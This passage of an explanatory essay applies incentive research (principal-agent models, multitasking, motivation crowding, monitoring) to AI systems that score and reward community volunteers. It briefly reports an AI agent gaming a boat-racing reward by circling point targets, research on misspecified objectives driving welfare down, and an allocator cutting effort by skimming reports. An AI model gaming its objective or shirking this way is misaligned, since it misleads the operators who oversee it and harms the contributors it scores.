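# What research on incentives predicts when AI agents allocate work and rewards in communities

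## What an AI allocator does, and the research on incentives

An AI allocator is an AI system that scores people's contributions, assigns them tasks or divides rewards among them. Open-source software projects, volunteer networks and other communities that depend on shared work have begun to use such systems for decisions that a committee or the longest-standing member used to make. Contributors are the people whose work the system scores, assigns or rewards, whether or not they are paid. The operator is the community that sets up the system and is responsible for it, or the body acting for that community.

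Economists and psychologists have studied for decades how people respond when someone measures and rewards their work, mostly in schemes that other people ran. Much of what they found should apply to AI allocators because the contributors are the same sort of people, but some of it may not because an AI now judges their work.

### Scoring, assigning and rewarding

Scoring a contribution means giving it a number or rank that rewards or tasks depend on. Volunteer networks have taken a first step towards this. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language model used at 412 Food Rescue, an American network whose volunteers carry surplus food from businesses to organisations that serve poor communities. Since May 2025, the model has sorted volunteers' feedback and ranked the donors and recipients, but not the volunteers.

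Assigning means deciding who gets which task, or who hears about it first. Food-rescue platforms do this when they use an algorithm to choose which volunteers to notify about a trip. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (Tang, Raman and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem.

Rewarding means dividing money, goods or standing. Funders of open-source software have gone furthest with this. For example, the tea protocol pays developers in crypto tokens. In Deep Funding, AI models decide how to split a fund and a jury spot-checks them, according to Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide*.

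One system can do all three jobs, and in practice they are hard to separate because a score can influence what people do even when it has no official consequences. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the examples of a credit score and a university exam, where people put effort into whatever features the classifier uses and so change what is being measured. An operator who publishes a ranking therefore creates an incentive even without attaching a prize to it.

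### An invented example

A hypothetical food-sharing network has 60 unpaid volunteers in a mid-sized town. They collect unsold food from shops, sort it in a church hall and hand it out to households. The operator, an elected committee of five, has set up an AI agent with access to the shift calendar, the volunteers' check-ins and a log of the kilograms each volunteer delivers. Every week the agent assigns the shifts, scores each volunteer's contributions from the past week and awards one point per unit of score. Volunteers exchange points for goods that local shops donate, such as coffee or kitchenware. The committee's instruction to the agent is to keep the shifts filled and get as much food as possible to households.

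The log leaves out much of the work that keeps this network going, such as scrubbing the fridges, taking a nervous newcomer along on a first round, and smoothing things over with a supermarket manager who is tired of late pick-ups.

### The principal-agent model

Economists analyse such arrangements with the principal-agent model. A principal wants work done, and an agent chooses how much effort to put in and bears the burden of it. ("Agent" here means whoever does the work, not a software agent.) The principal cannot see the effort, only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck, so pay can depend only on the result. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), written for the award to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, attributes this incentive problem to conflicting interests and imperfect measurement. The problem arises only when both are present, because a worker who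 wants exactly what the employer wants needs no incentive, and an employer who sees every action can pay for the right ones.

Dütting and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small numerical example in which the agent has three levels of effort and the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
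| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Suppose the principal does not observe effort, and pays 1 for the middling result and 3 for the best one. Moderate effort earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of effort. High effort earns 8/3, or 2/3 after its cost. The agent therefore chooses moderate effort, and the principal keeps 2 on average. If the principal stops paying for the middling result, moderate and high effort both leave the agent with 1/2. The model assumes the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so the agent chooses high effort. The average payment rises from 2 to 2.5, but the average result rises from 4 to 6, so the principal now keeps 3.5.

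The trick works only because the principal in the example knows every cost and probability in the table. Dütting and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of such finely tuned contracts, which small errors in the inputs can upset. No volunteer committee has a table like that. Simpler rules are more realistic, and the simplest is linear:

reward = α × score + β

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) builds its theory on this form. The agent receives the fixed part β whatever the score. The incentive strength α is how much the reward changes when the score changes by one unit. The agent chooses the effort that maximizes α times the expected score, minus the personal burden of that effort. Since β does not affect that choice, a thank-you gift that everyone receives should not change effort in the model. In the invented network, α is one point and β is zero.

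### Two delegations, one on top of the other

An AI allocator creates two principal-agent relations. The operator delegates the managing to the AI, and the AI, now in the principal's position, tries to get work out of the contributors:

operator → AI allocator → contributors

Chains of this kind are familiar from human hierarchies. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a client who hires a wealth manager who uses an AI system. The manager is the client's agent and the AI's principal. The AI is at the end of that chain, whereas an AI allocator is in the middle, above people who have their own interests and can react to what it does.

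An operator controls an AI through a specification rather than through pay. Kurz and colleagues treat the AI as a pure executor, and the human designs its specification: the objective, the permitted options and the information the system may rely on. Testing can find where the system departs from its specification, but what the specification leaves out is harder to find. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare these omissions to the gaps in an incomplete contract. People who draft contracts cannot foresee every circumstance, find it too costly to write down those they do foresee, and cannot put some of what they care about into terms that a court could check. People who write objectives for AI systems face much the same obstacles. In the paper's example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to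 circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world of limited resources in which a principal cares about several things but the AI's objective covers only some of them. The paper derives the conditions under which optimising that objective without end drives the principal's overall welfare arbitrarily low. The theorem doesn't predict the outcome of a weekly rota for 60 volunteers, which involves nothing like endless optimisation. The mechanism is still recognisable at that scale, because the easiest way to find resources for what the objective includes is to take them from what it omits. The paper also finds that the principal can do better by updating the objective over time.

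Food rescue is a real case of harm from the aim an operator sets. Researchers had designed notification algorithms to keep volunteers engaged and get trips claimed, but the aim didn't account for geography. According to Tang and colleagues, an earlier analysis found completion rates of almost 90% in areas such as downtown and 40% in some outer suburbs. Part of that gap reflects where people live, since the central region had 720 volunteers nearby and the least favoured one had 85. But Tang and colleagues hold that the algorithms widened the gap, which could happen without any volunteer shirking or cheating.

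The AI can also give contributors harmful incentives even when the committee's aim is sound. Suppose the committee asks for fewer households to go without, and the AI turns this into a score that counts check-ins. Volunteers then have a reason to split one long shift into three short ones. The score will probably also omit anything the committee forgets to mention, which gives 60 people a reason to neglect it. They may not report the problem, either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes, drawing on research on human organisations, that a steep difference in authority can keep less experienced workers from voicing doubts about a request.

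Researchers disagree about whether an AI allocator has interests of its own. Kurz and colleagues assume it has none. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, recommend treating AI systems as self-interested players, partly because the companies that supply them are self-interested. For instance, a flat subscription gives the provider a reason to settle for cheaper, worse work. They acknowledge that this partly conflates the system with its provider. The dispute matters less to an operator than it may seem, because an allocator that skims a volunteer's long report to save computation will misjudge it whatever the cause is called. Wording the instructions more carefully would not reveal the error, so somebody has to look at the scores.

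The households that receive the food are not part of either relation. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that such people should be distinguished from whoever delegates the task, because they bear consequences without having authorised anything and need their own ways to complain and get redress.

### How rewards go wrong

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, updated in 1995, is an early statement of the trouble with rewards. Kerr argues that people find out what gets rewarded and then do those things, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. In one example, an insurance company wanted accurate payment of surgical claims and measured accuracy by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Because customers complained when they were underpaid but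 mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid, new clerks soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The causes Kerr lists include a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much weight on whatever is easy to see.

Kerr's article is a collection of cases, and he recalls adding data only as a compromise with reviewers who disliked the tone. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can then be sensible. That defence assumes somebody weighed the goals against each other, so it gives little support to a score that counts kilograms because kilograms happened to be in the log.

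Later research distinguishes three failures.

Multitasking distortion is a shift of effort from unmeasured work to measured work when only the measured work is rewarded. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teaching clear writing, though the teacher may be working honestly and as hard as ever.

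Metric gaming is raising a score without doing more of the work the score is meant to reflect. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve a performance rating. In the food network, a volunteer could log the same crate twice.

Motivation crowding is a change, usually a fall, in a person's own motivation caused by a reward, a penalty or monitoring. For example, a volunteer who used to deliver food because neighbours needed it may begin to ask whether the points are worth the petrol. Kerr grants that some people do good work without any formal reward, and calls the organisation in such cases "only a fortunate bystander", but he does not consider that the organisation might weaken their motivation by introducing rewards.

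### Why a community is not a firm

Most of the theory has an employer in mind. Taken literally, the simple model predicts that the invented network should not exist. An agent in it takes part only if the reward covers the cost of the effort, and before the points scheme the reward was nothing. Something else must have been bringing people to the church hall. Meluso, Casari and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, draw on a review of why people write open-source software: enjoyment, altruism, ideology and attachment to the group, alongside reputation, learning, pay and career. One can add a term for this to the contributor's side of the sum:

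α × score + β + own motivation − cost of effort

In a firm, the wage is usually the main incentive, so a designer can often treat workers' own motivation as a constant. In a volunteer network, that motivation may be nearly the only thing that keeps people there. If changing α, or simply having a score, reduces it, the operator can lose more effort than the points add.

Volunteers can also quit just by not opening the app, and unlike the staff of a shop with an AI manager, such as Andon Market, they lose no wages. At Food Rescue U.S., another platform that relies on volunteers for transport, volunteers claim about 78% of trips without any prompting from the platform, according to *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing* (2020). The platform sends notifications for the rest, but in many places it contacts a volunteer at most once a week because it worries that too many notifications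 will put people off. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when performance is hard to measure, an employer can pay a fixed wage and restrict what staff do with their time instead of using incentive pay. A community can't do much of this because it pays no wages and has little authority over how its members spend their time.

Communities also have work that nobody lists. Firms have plenty of it too, but a job description and a salary cover some of it by default. *Invisible Labor* (2025) cites a classification of this work into teamwork, physical care of the workplace, emotional labour and administration, and notes that contributor pages may credit a person's coding role while leaving all of it out. Meluso and colleagues surveyed 142 open-source developers, who reported that about two in three of their tasks were more likely to be invisible than visible, and that half of their work brought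 no compensation of any kind, including credit. These are self-reported estimates from a modest sample, so the exact shares deserve little weight. It is easier to check what automated tools record, and many, including GitHub's activity charts, count only code as a contribution. An allocator that learns from such records starts with no data on moderation, event organising or user support, and the AI agent in the food network would likewise start with no data on the work done on the fridges.

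## Deciding whether to attach a reward

The food-sharing network's committee has to decide whether volunteers should get anything for their scores before it settles which jobs the AI should score. If a volunteer's own motivation stays the same, a reward can only add an incentive on top of it. Researchers call it "crowding out" when a reward reduces that motivation and "crowding in" when a reward increases it.

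Suppose, using invented numbers, that a volunteer's effort equals their own motivation plus the reward. Their own motivation is 6 without a reward, and any reward, whatever its size, cuts it to 4. A reward smaller than 2 would therefore reduce their total effort.

| Situation | Own motivation | Reward | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Small reward | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Larger reward | 4 | 3 | 7 |
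| Reward withdrawn, if the loss lasts | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A reward has to be worth more than 2 before it raises effort, and even the larger reward, worth 3, adds only one unit. A committee that gives the larger reward for ten weeks gains ten units of effort. After the shops stop donating coffee, it loses two units a week, so the gain is gone within five weeks. All of this depends on whether the drop from 6 to 4 really happens, how big it is and how long it lasts.

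### Why motivation might fall

Psychologists usually start from autonomy, the sense of acting by one's own choice. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) describes self-determination theory, the dominant account based on autonomy. According to this theory, an incentive controls people from outside, and people who feel controlled get less out of the work itself. A related idea is that people infer their own motives much as an onlooker would. A volunteer who has sorted vegetables for points all winter may conclude that the points were the reason, and stop sorting when the points end.

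Economists have put more weight on what people infer from an offer. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, model a principal who knows something the agent does not, such as how unpleasant the task is or how well the agent is likely to do it. After the principal picks a reward, the agent considers why the principal thought it necessary, then decides how hard to work. As in ordinary agency theory, the principal has to weigh the cost of the reward against the effort it would buy if the agent's beliefs stayed the same. The principal also has to consider how the reward changes those beliefs and, through them, the agent's effort.

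In this model, a reward crowds out motivation only if the principal is better informed than the agent and is more willing to offer a reward when the news is bad. If principals mostly rewarded the promising cases, an offer would be good news and motivation would rise. The damage comes late because the reward makes up for some of the bad news while it lasts. Once the reward ends, the bad news continues to lower the agent's motivation.

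An AI allocator could easily meet the first condition. After two years of logged shifts, it has data that a newcomer lacks on which rounds people drop out of. If the agent puts a bonus on the Thursday round, the newcomer can reasonably guess that people avoid it. A volunteer who has driven that round for five years learns nothing from the bonus, so on this account long-standing volunteers are the safest people to reward.

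A reward can also make people see a favour as a transaction. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey in Swiss cantons where the government was considering a nuclear waste site. Support for hosting the site in one's own community fell by half when the question included public compensation. People who might have accepted the site as a civic duty apparently treated the compensation as a price and found it too low.

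Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, doubt that the "bad news" model suits charity, voting or blood donation, where the organiser rarely knows more about the task than the giver. For such cases they propose that a reward spoils the signal a good deed sends about the person who does it. A person who contributes an amount *a*, at a reward of *y* per unit, gets:

(vₐ + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μₐ·E(vₐ | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y)

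Here vₐ and v_y are how much the person cares about the cause and about money, and C(a) is the burden of contributing. The last two terms are about reputation. Given the contribution a and the reward y, E(vₐ | a, y) is how public-spirited other people judge the person to be, and E(v_y | a, y) is how greedy. The weights μₐ and μ_y grow with the number of people who hear about the deed. A higher y raises the first term, but it also makes onlookers less sure why anyone is contributing. In the model, this doubt can outweigh the reward, so that total contributions fall as the reward rises, possibly with a sharp drop as soon as the reward is above zero.

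Suppose a volunteer on the early shift at the church hall has a motivation of 6, made up of 2 for helping and 4 for being thought generous. Without points, only 12 people work the shift, all of them generous. Points bring in 12 more who want the coffee. A volunteer on the rota is now only 50% likely to be generous, so being on it earns half the regard, worth 2 instead of 4. Motivation drops from 6 to 4, although nobody cares any less about the households. Bénabou and Tirole add that the same reasoning works without an audience, because people also judge themselves by what they do.

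### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence is about a penalty, but it bears on rewards because it shows what can happen when somebody puts a price on behaviour that had none. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four. The contract did not specify what would happen if parents came late, and in practice a teacher waited with the child. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time), added to the monthly bill. A babysitter then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres cancelled the fine at the start of week 17.

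| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled after the fine was introduced and did not fall when it was cancelled. Managers told any parent who asked that the fine had been a temporary trial, but this evidently did not restore the old arrangement either. The count ended four weeks after the cancellation, so the study cannot show whether parents would have gradually returned to their earlier habits over a year.

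It is less clear that anybody's motivation changed, and Gneezy and Rustichini's own formal model does not assume that it did. Before the fine, parents could not be sure what a manager might do if they were late too often, and the worst case was losing their child's place. Once there was a fine, they had reason to think that the worst case was paying 10 shekels. This fits the gradual rise in lateness over three or four weeks, as if parents were testing the limits. The paper's title suggests the other reading, in which the teacher's staying late changed from a favour into a service with a price. Both readings give a similar warning for a volunteer network. If the committee docks points for a missed shift, volunteers may decide that the only consequence is a lost coffee.

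*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the earlier study in ten centres, with changes that included allowing an outside economist to phone the managers and check. Lateness again rose with the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. Records for each family showed that the increase was largest among those who had often been late already, which doesn't quite fit the idea that the fine mainly wore down the goodwill of considerate parents. By contrast, when online survey respondents imagined the day-care situation, a fine made them less inclined to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. Parents' actual behaviour seems a better guide than imagined behaviour, but the same two researchers ran both field studies in the same country.

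### Small payments

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studies rewards proper. Its 1998 working paper version, *Pay Enough*, lists every participant's result. In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa each received 60 shekels for coming and then answered 50 questions from a test like those used for university admission. The researchers split them into four groups of 40 and offered each group a different payment per correct answer.

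| Payment per correct answer (shekels) | Average correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 34.1 |

In the other experiment, teenagers went door to door in pairs collecting for charity, in three groups of 30 pairs. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who received a sum equal to 1% of what they raised collected 154, and pairs on 10% collected 219. The organisers had told all of them that everyone would learn how much each pair collected. Bénabou and Tirole would expect a reward to spoil the signal in that sort of setting.

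These results are weaker than their fame suggests. The drop from no payment to a tiny one had a p-value of about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second, so each could fairly easily be due to chance. Much of the difference also came from people who hardly tried. Eleven students in the 0.1-shekel group answered fewer than 16 questions correctly, against six in the unpaid group. Without them, the averages are 30.7 and 33.1, and the difference is no longer significant. Decision Science News reports that the largest gap between the median scores at different pay levels was 13 answers, the same as the gap between the lower and upper quartiles within the one-shekel group. An operator who wants better work may therefore gain as much from choosing who does a job as from changing what it pays.

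The experiments do not show why small payments did worse. The offer may have turned a favour to the researchers into a badly paid job, or it may have suggested that the test was hard or boring. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) find both explanations plausible but stress that they have quite different implications. If a reward makes a task seem hard or boring, an operator can explain why the reward exists. An explanation would help much less if volunteers now feel underpaid.

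Gneezy and Rustichini also asked other students to play the employer. These students earned one shekel for each correct answer their worker gave, and could offer the worker a tenth of that. Of the 53 students, 46 chose to pay, and judging by the averages, this got them fewer correct answers than paying nothing would have. A committee that feels sure a small reward can't hurt could be wrong in the same way.

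### What the pooled experiments show

Several teams have pooled many experiments, since a single one can mislead. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. The typical design follows a 1971 experiment in which students worked on a puzzle, some of them for money, and the experimenter then left them alone to see how long they kept playing. On this measure, rewards for taking part lowered motivation by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Self-reported interest in the task fell by less, 0.15 with rewards for taking part and 0.17 with rewards for finishing. Praise raised motivation on the first measure by 0.33 and self-reported interest by 0.31.

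Most of these tasks were already enjoyable, and the studies measured what people did after the reward stopped. The result is therefore relevant to the last row of the invented calculation, where the reward has gone, and much less to the middle rows. The result also depends on how one sorts the studies. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) reviewed the same literature in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* and called the pervasive harm a myth. An earlier analysis by Cameron and Pierce had concluded that the negative effects were limited and that teachers and employers could easily prevent them. Still, both camps find that praise helps and that some tangible rewards, promised in advance for interesting work, do harm.

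Cerasoli and colleagues studied the more practical question of how well people perform when they have both an incentive and their own motivation. Across 183 samples with more than 212,000 people, people's own motivation correlated with their performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, with or without an incentive. It mattered less when the incentive depended directly on performance. Motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted how much they did. These are correlations, and the link between motivation and performance may well arise partly because people come to enjoy what they are good at. Still, the findings suggest that points might get more crates moved in the food network, but the committee shouldn't expect them to improve the way someone calms an angry supermarket manager.

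The more recent *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics papers, on outcomes from school grades to blood donation, and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to be published more often than dull ones. After the correction, the effect of money on performance was zero or tiny in every context examined in field experiments, and a correlation of 0.07 in laboratory experiments. Incentives had even less effect on grades and helping others than on games and paid work. The average experiment therefore shows neither the boost that standard economics predicts nor a collapse in performance, though an average near zero may include gains in some places and losses in others.

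Blood donation is the oldest test case for this idea. Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying donors could reduce the supply. In a Swedish experiment by Mellström and Johannesson (2008), an offer of money cut the share of women willing to become donors by nearly half but had no clear effect on men. The drop disappeared when the women could give the money to a charity, as one would expect if they had disliked appearing to donate for pay. But the participants were not yet donors. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of actual donation and found that nearly all rewards, such as gift cards and time off work, increased it. In an experiment involving a food bank, pay did not crowd out effort either. On this evidence, crowding out is a risk in particular settings, but a committee would be wrong to treat it as the normal result of rewarding people.

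### Awards and automatic praise

Recognition is cheaper than pay and has a better record on motivation, but its effect depends on who gives it and how. Jana Gallus (2017) ran a field experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, where many new editors leave soon after they start. She gave a symbolic award, with no money attached, to randomly chosen newcomers who qualified for it. More of them stayed active than qualifying newcomers who didn't receive it, and the difference lasted at least a year. Since most editors write under pseudonyms, the award could do little for their careers.

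An AI allocator can automate praise at no cost. *Motivating Crowdworkers with Nonmonetary Incentives and Payment Framing* (Adena, Janowska-Widomska and Harke, 2026) tested stock praise on more than 5,500 crowdworkers, people who do short paid jobs online. They rated articles, a task that Adena and Harke (2021) chose in *Complex tasks and motivating crowdworkers* because it needs attention but is hard to grade. Some workers saw phrases such as "Great work!" and "Well done!" regardless of how well they had done. These workers were more satisfied with the job, but their performance and motivation hardly changed.

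The experiments differ in almost everything besides who gave the praise, so it would be rash to conclude that praise works from people and fails from machines. Wikipedia's newcomers were unpaid and had joined a community, and their experiment measured who stayed. The crowdworkers were paid and temporary, and their experiment measured mainly the work. Still, the contrast has a plausible explanation. People can learn about their standing in a community they hope to belong to from an award that only some receive, but not from a phrase that appears regardless of their work. An operator who wants the AI's thanks to matter to people should have the AI pick out real contributions and let a person send the message.

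In Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model, making good deeds more visible through public recognition usually brings more of them, but when people differ in how much they care about appearances, it also makes them suspect one another of acting for show. The same suspicion can stop people from turning down a reward, because a refusal also looks like a bid for approval. So a button that lets volunteers decline their points may get little use even if many would rather not have them.

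### Being watched

Scoring work requires keeping records of it, and people who have been working unchecked may do worse once somebody starts checking. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, studied this with 693 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. The workers copied details from 20 photographs of lacrosse matches for a flat dollar, and could skip a photograph by marking it as unreadable. Everyone did one round without checks. In the second round, half of them learned that a computer would count the photographs they marked as unreadable, and that they would lose the dollar if there were more than eight. The limit was generous, since only two of the 20 were unreadable, and workers could still cheat by typing in nonsense.

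The workers under control got 5.5% fewer photographs right than they otherwise would have. Output fell by 8.7% among the more motivated half, those who had put more time into the first round, and did not change significantly among the rest. The loss was 20.5% on the hardest third of the photographs, with no measurable loss on the easiest third.

Workers subject to control skipped fewer readable photographs, which the computer counted, but made 16.8% more errors in the ones they transcribed, which it did not count. An operator looking only at the monitored number would have missed those errors. In the food network, the same pattern would mean that people checked in more often but handled the crates less carefully. The committee would see the extra check-ins in the log and might conclude that the agent was working well.

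Herz and Zihlmann chose a check that was easy to get round because they wanted to isolate the harm. A check that actually stops people from shirking also has benefits, which other experiments have found. In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (2025), 244 people did a fiddly computer task and sometimes had to reach a minimum to get paid. When a human manager imposed the minimum, performance went up, but the workers were then less likely to trust that manager with any money in a later game. When an algorithm imposed it, performance didn't change. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite earlier work showing that the hidden harms of monitoring vanish when people consider it legitimate, and three recent meta-analyses of automated monitoring that found more stress but no consistent gain in performance.

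Timing probably also matters. Herz and Zihlmann introduced control into a job that people had already been doing without it, which makes it easy to read as distrust. They warn that their result may not hold for people who join knowing about the checks. Most communities that bring in an AI allocator are adding control to existing work. A volunteer who has had a key to the church hall for six years and now has to check in by phone has some reason to wonder what changed. The committee can lessen the problem by logging only what it has a reason to log, such as fridge temperatures, and explaining that reason.

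### Leaving it alone, saying thank you or paying properly

The committee should attach no reward to work that people already do willingly and that calls for care. Volunteers were delivering food before the points scheme began. A coffee for doing so is a small, tangible reward, promised in advance, for something they chose to do, which is close to the combination that did worst in the laboratory. If the shops want to give coffee away, the committee can share it out at the end of the season without announcing it beforehand or looking at the scores. The early psychological experiments found no loss of motivation from unexpected rewards or from rewards that did not depend on performance.

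Recognition suits work that people do not mind doing but that nobody notices, such as taking a newcomer along on a first round. It also suits newcomers, given the Wikipedia result. It works poorly for a job that volunteers avoid, because praise does not shorten the job.

Scrubbing the fridges may be such a job. If someone has little motivation to do it, payment can't reduce that motivation by much. In the calculation, motivation that starts at 1 cannot fall by 2. It is also fairly easy to see whether the fridges are clean, so paying is less likely to reduce quality in ways the network can't observe. If the committee pays, it should offer something close to what the work would earn elsewhere, since the evidence for harm is mostly about token amounts. Nobody can say in general how large a payment must be to stop being a token. For the Haifa students, the threshold was somewhere between a tenth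 of a shekel and one shekel per answer, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect it to be hard to find in real life. The committee also needs to know that it can keep paying, because if a grant runs out in six months, it may find no one willing to clean the fridges for free.

The invented network already awards points, so its committee is deciding whether to remove them. Platforms do remove such features, as GitHub did with the streak counters on its profile pages. The day-care studies suggest that the committee should not expect the old motivation to return immediately, and should plan for fewer people on the rota in the weeks after the points end. That motivation is more likely among people who join afterwards, because they will never have had points to lose.

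## Choosing what to score and how strongly to reward it

If the food-sharing network keeps its points for some jobs, the committee has to decide which jobs earn them and how many points each unit of work earns. The choice also affects the jobs that earn nothing, because volunteers have limited free time. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but as Holmstrom and Milgrom stress, it also affects how they divide their attention among their duties.

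### A volunteer with two jobs

Suppose a volunteer can put effort into shifts (a₁), which the AI scores, and into training newcomers (a₂), which it does not. The volunteer cares about both jobs and gains 6 per unit of effort on either. Points add a reward of b per unit on shifts. Effort also has a cost:

cost = ½(a₁² + a₂²) + 0.5·a₁·a₂

Because of the last term, the more shifts someone has worked this week, the harder an extra hour of training is for them. The calculation keeps the gain fixed at 6, so it doesn't account for motivation crowding.

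The volunteer adds effort to each job until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. For shifts, one more unit costs a₁ + 0.5·a₂ and brings in 6 + b. For training, it costs a₂ + 0.5·a₁ and brings in 6. That gives two equations:

a₁ + 0.5·a₂ = 6 + b

a₂ + 0.5·a₁ = 6

Their solution is:

a₁ = 4 + (4/3)·b

a₂ = 4 − (2/3)·b

Each extra point of reward adds 4/3 of a unit of shift effort and removes 2/3 of a unit of training. The volunteer still likes training as much but has less energy left for it.

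Now suppose a unit of training is worth three times as much to the network as a unit of shifts, because a newcomer who stays may work dozens of shifts.

| What earns 3 points per unit | Shifts | Training | Total effort | Value to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Shifts | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Shifts and training | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

If the committee rewarded only shifts, its log would correctly show shift effort doubling, but the network would be worse off. Rewarding both shifts and training raises the value to 24. Rewarding only training would raise it to 26, but only because a unit of shifts always counts as 1 in the sum. A real network that lost half its shift effort would leave food rotting in the shops.

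Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule for the best reward on the measured job. Without any luck or error in the score, it is:

b = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value of one more unit of the measured and the unmeasured job. C₁₂ is how much harder an extra unit of one job makes it to add to the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured job gets harder as someone does more of it. The "best" reward takes into account the volunteer's burden as well as the network's benefit. In the example, b = 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. A negative reward would mean charging people for working shifts, so the committee should offer none. The best reward is positive only if training is worth less than twice as much as shifts. If the two are worth the same, the best reward is 0.5, half of what it would be if shifts were the only job.

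How rewarding shifts affects training depends on the sign of C₁₂. If doing one job makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and rewarding shifts also increases training. This could happen if experienced volunteers usually trained newcomers by taking them along on a round.

In the opposite case, both jobs draw on a single pool of hours and the person doesn't mind how to divide them. Even a small reward for the measured job then leads the person to give it all their attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and the date is easy to check. A builder who hurried for the bonus would cut back on courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. Commercial construction contracts often do have such clauses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom explain by commercial buyers' ability to specify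 and check quality. A person who doesn't mind how to divide the hours is also willing to follow a request, so a committee that pays nothing for shifts can ask for more training.

### A precise score of the wrong thing

The kilogram log might be accurate to ten grams and still be a bad basis for points. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) makes the general point. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his model, the worker faces varying circumstances that the employer cannot tell apart, and the measure gives the wrong amount of credit in some of them. The worker then puts in effort on the wrong occasions. A useful score has to rise when extra effort does more good, in each situation where a contributor has a choice.

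Suppose a volunteer has time for one pick-up. A greengrocer has 40 kg of potatoes, and a café has 10 kg of ready meals that households without a cooker could eat. If volunteers earn points by weight, this one has a reason to fetch the potatoes even when the hall is full of them. More accurate scales wouldn't change that. Calling ten randomly chosen households each month would give a much rougher measure, but it would at least depend on whether people had something they could eat.

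Records from before the points system can hide this problem. Heavy loads may well have been useful then, because volunteers fetched whatever the households needed. An AI trained on those records would find that weight predicts usefulness, but the link weakens once people choose crates by weight to earn points.

According to *Misaligned Agents* (2026), which studies how companies pay managers, the best available contract puts more weight on what the company can measure well, and managers then put too many resources there. Raising the reward for work that is measured poorly makes gaming and misallocation worse. The 24 in the table therefore applies only if the AI can score training about as well as shifts. The paper's remedy is to choose managers more carefully. For the food network, that might mean asking people who like teaching to do the training, without awarding points for it.

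### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

Factory work allows a fairly direct test of the theory, because managers can count items more easily than they can judge their quality. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran an experiment with workers who did jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting clock parts. According to the working paper version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015), the 126 workers belonged to five firms in Fujian, in south-eastern China. Their managers recorded how much each person produced but inspected at most 5% of the goods, without noting who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked everything.

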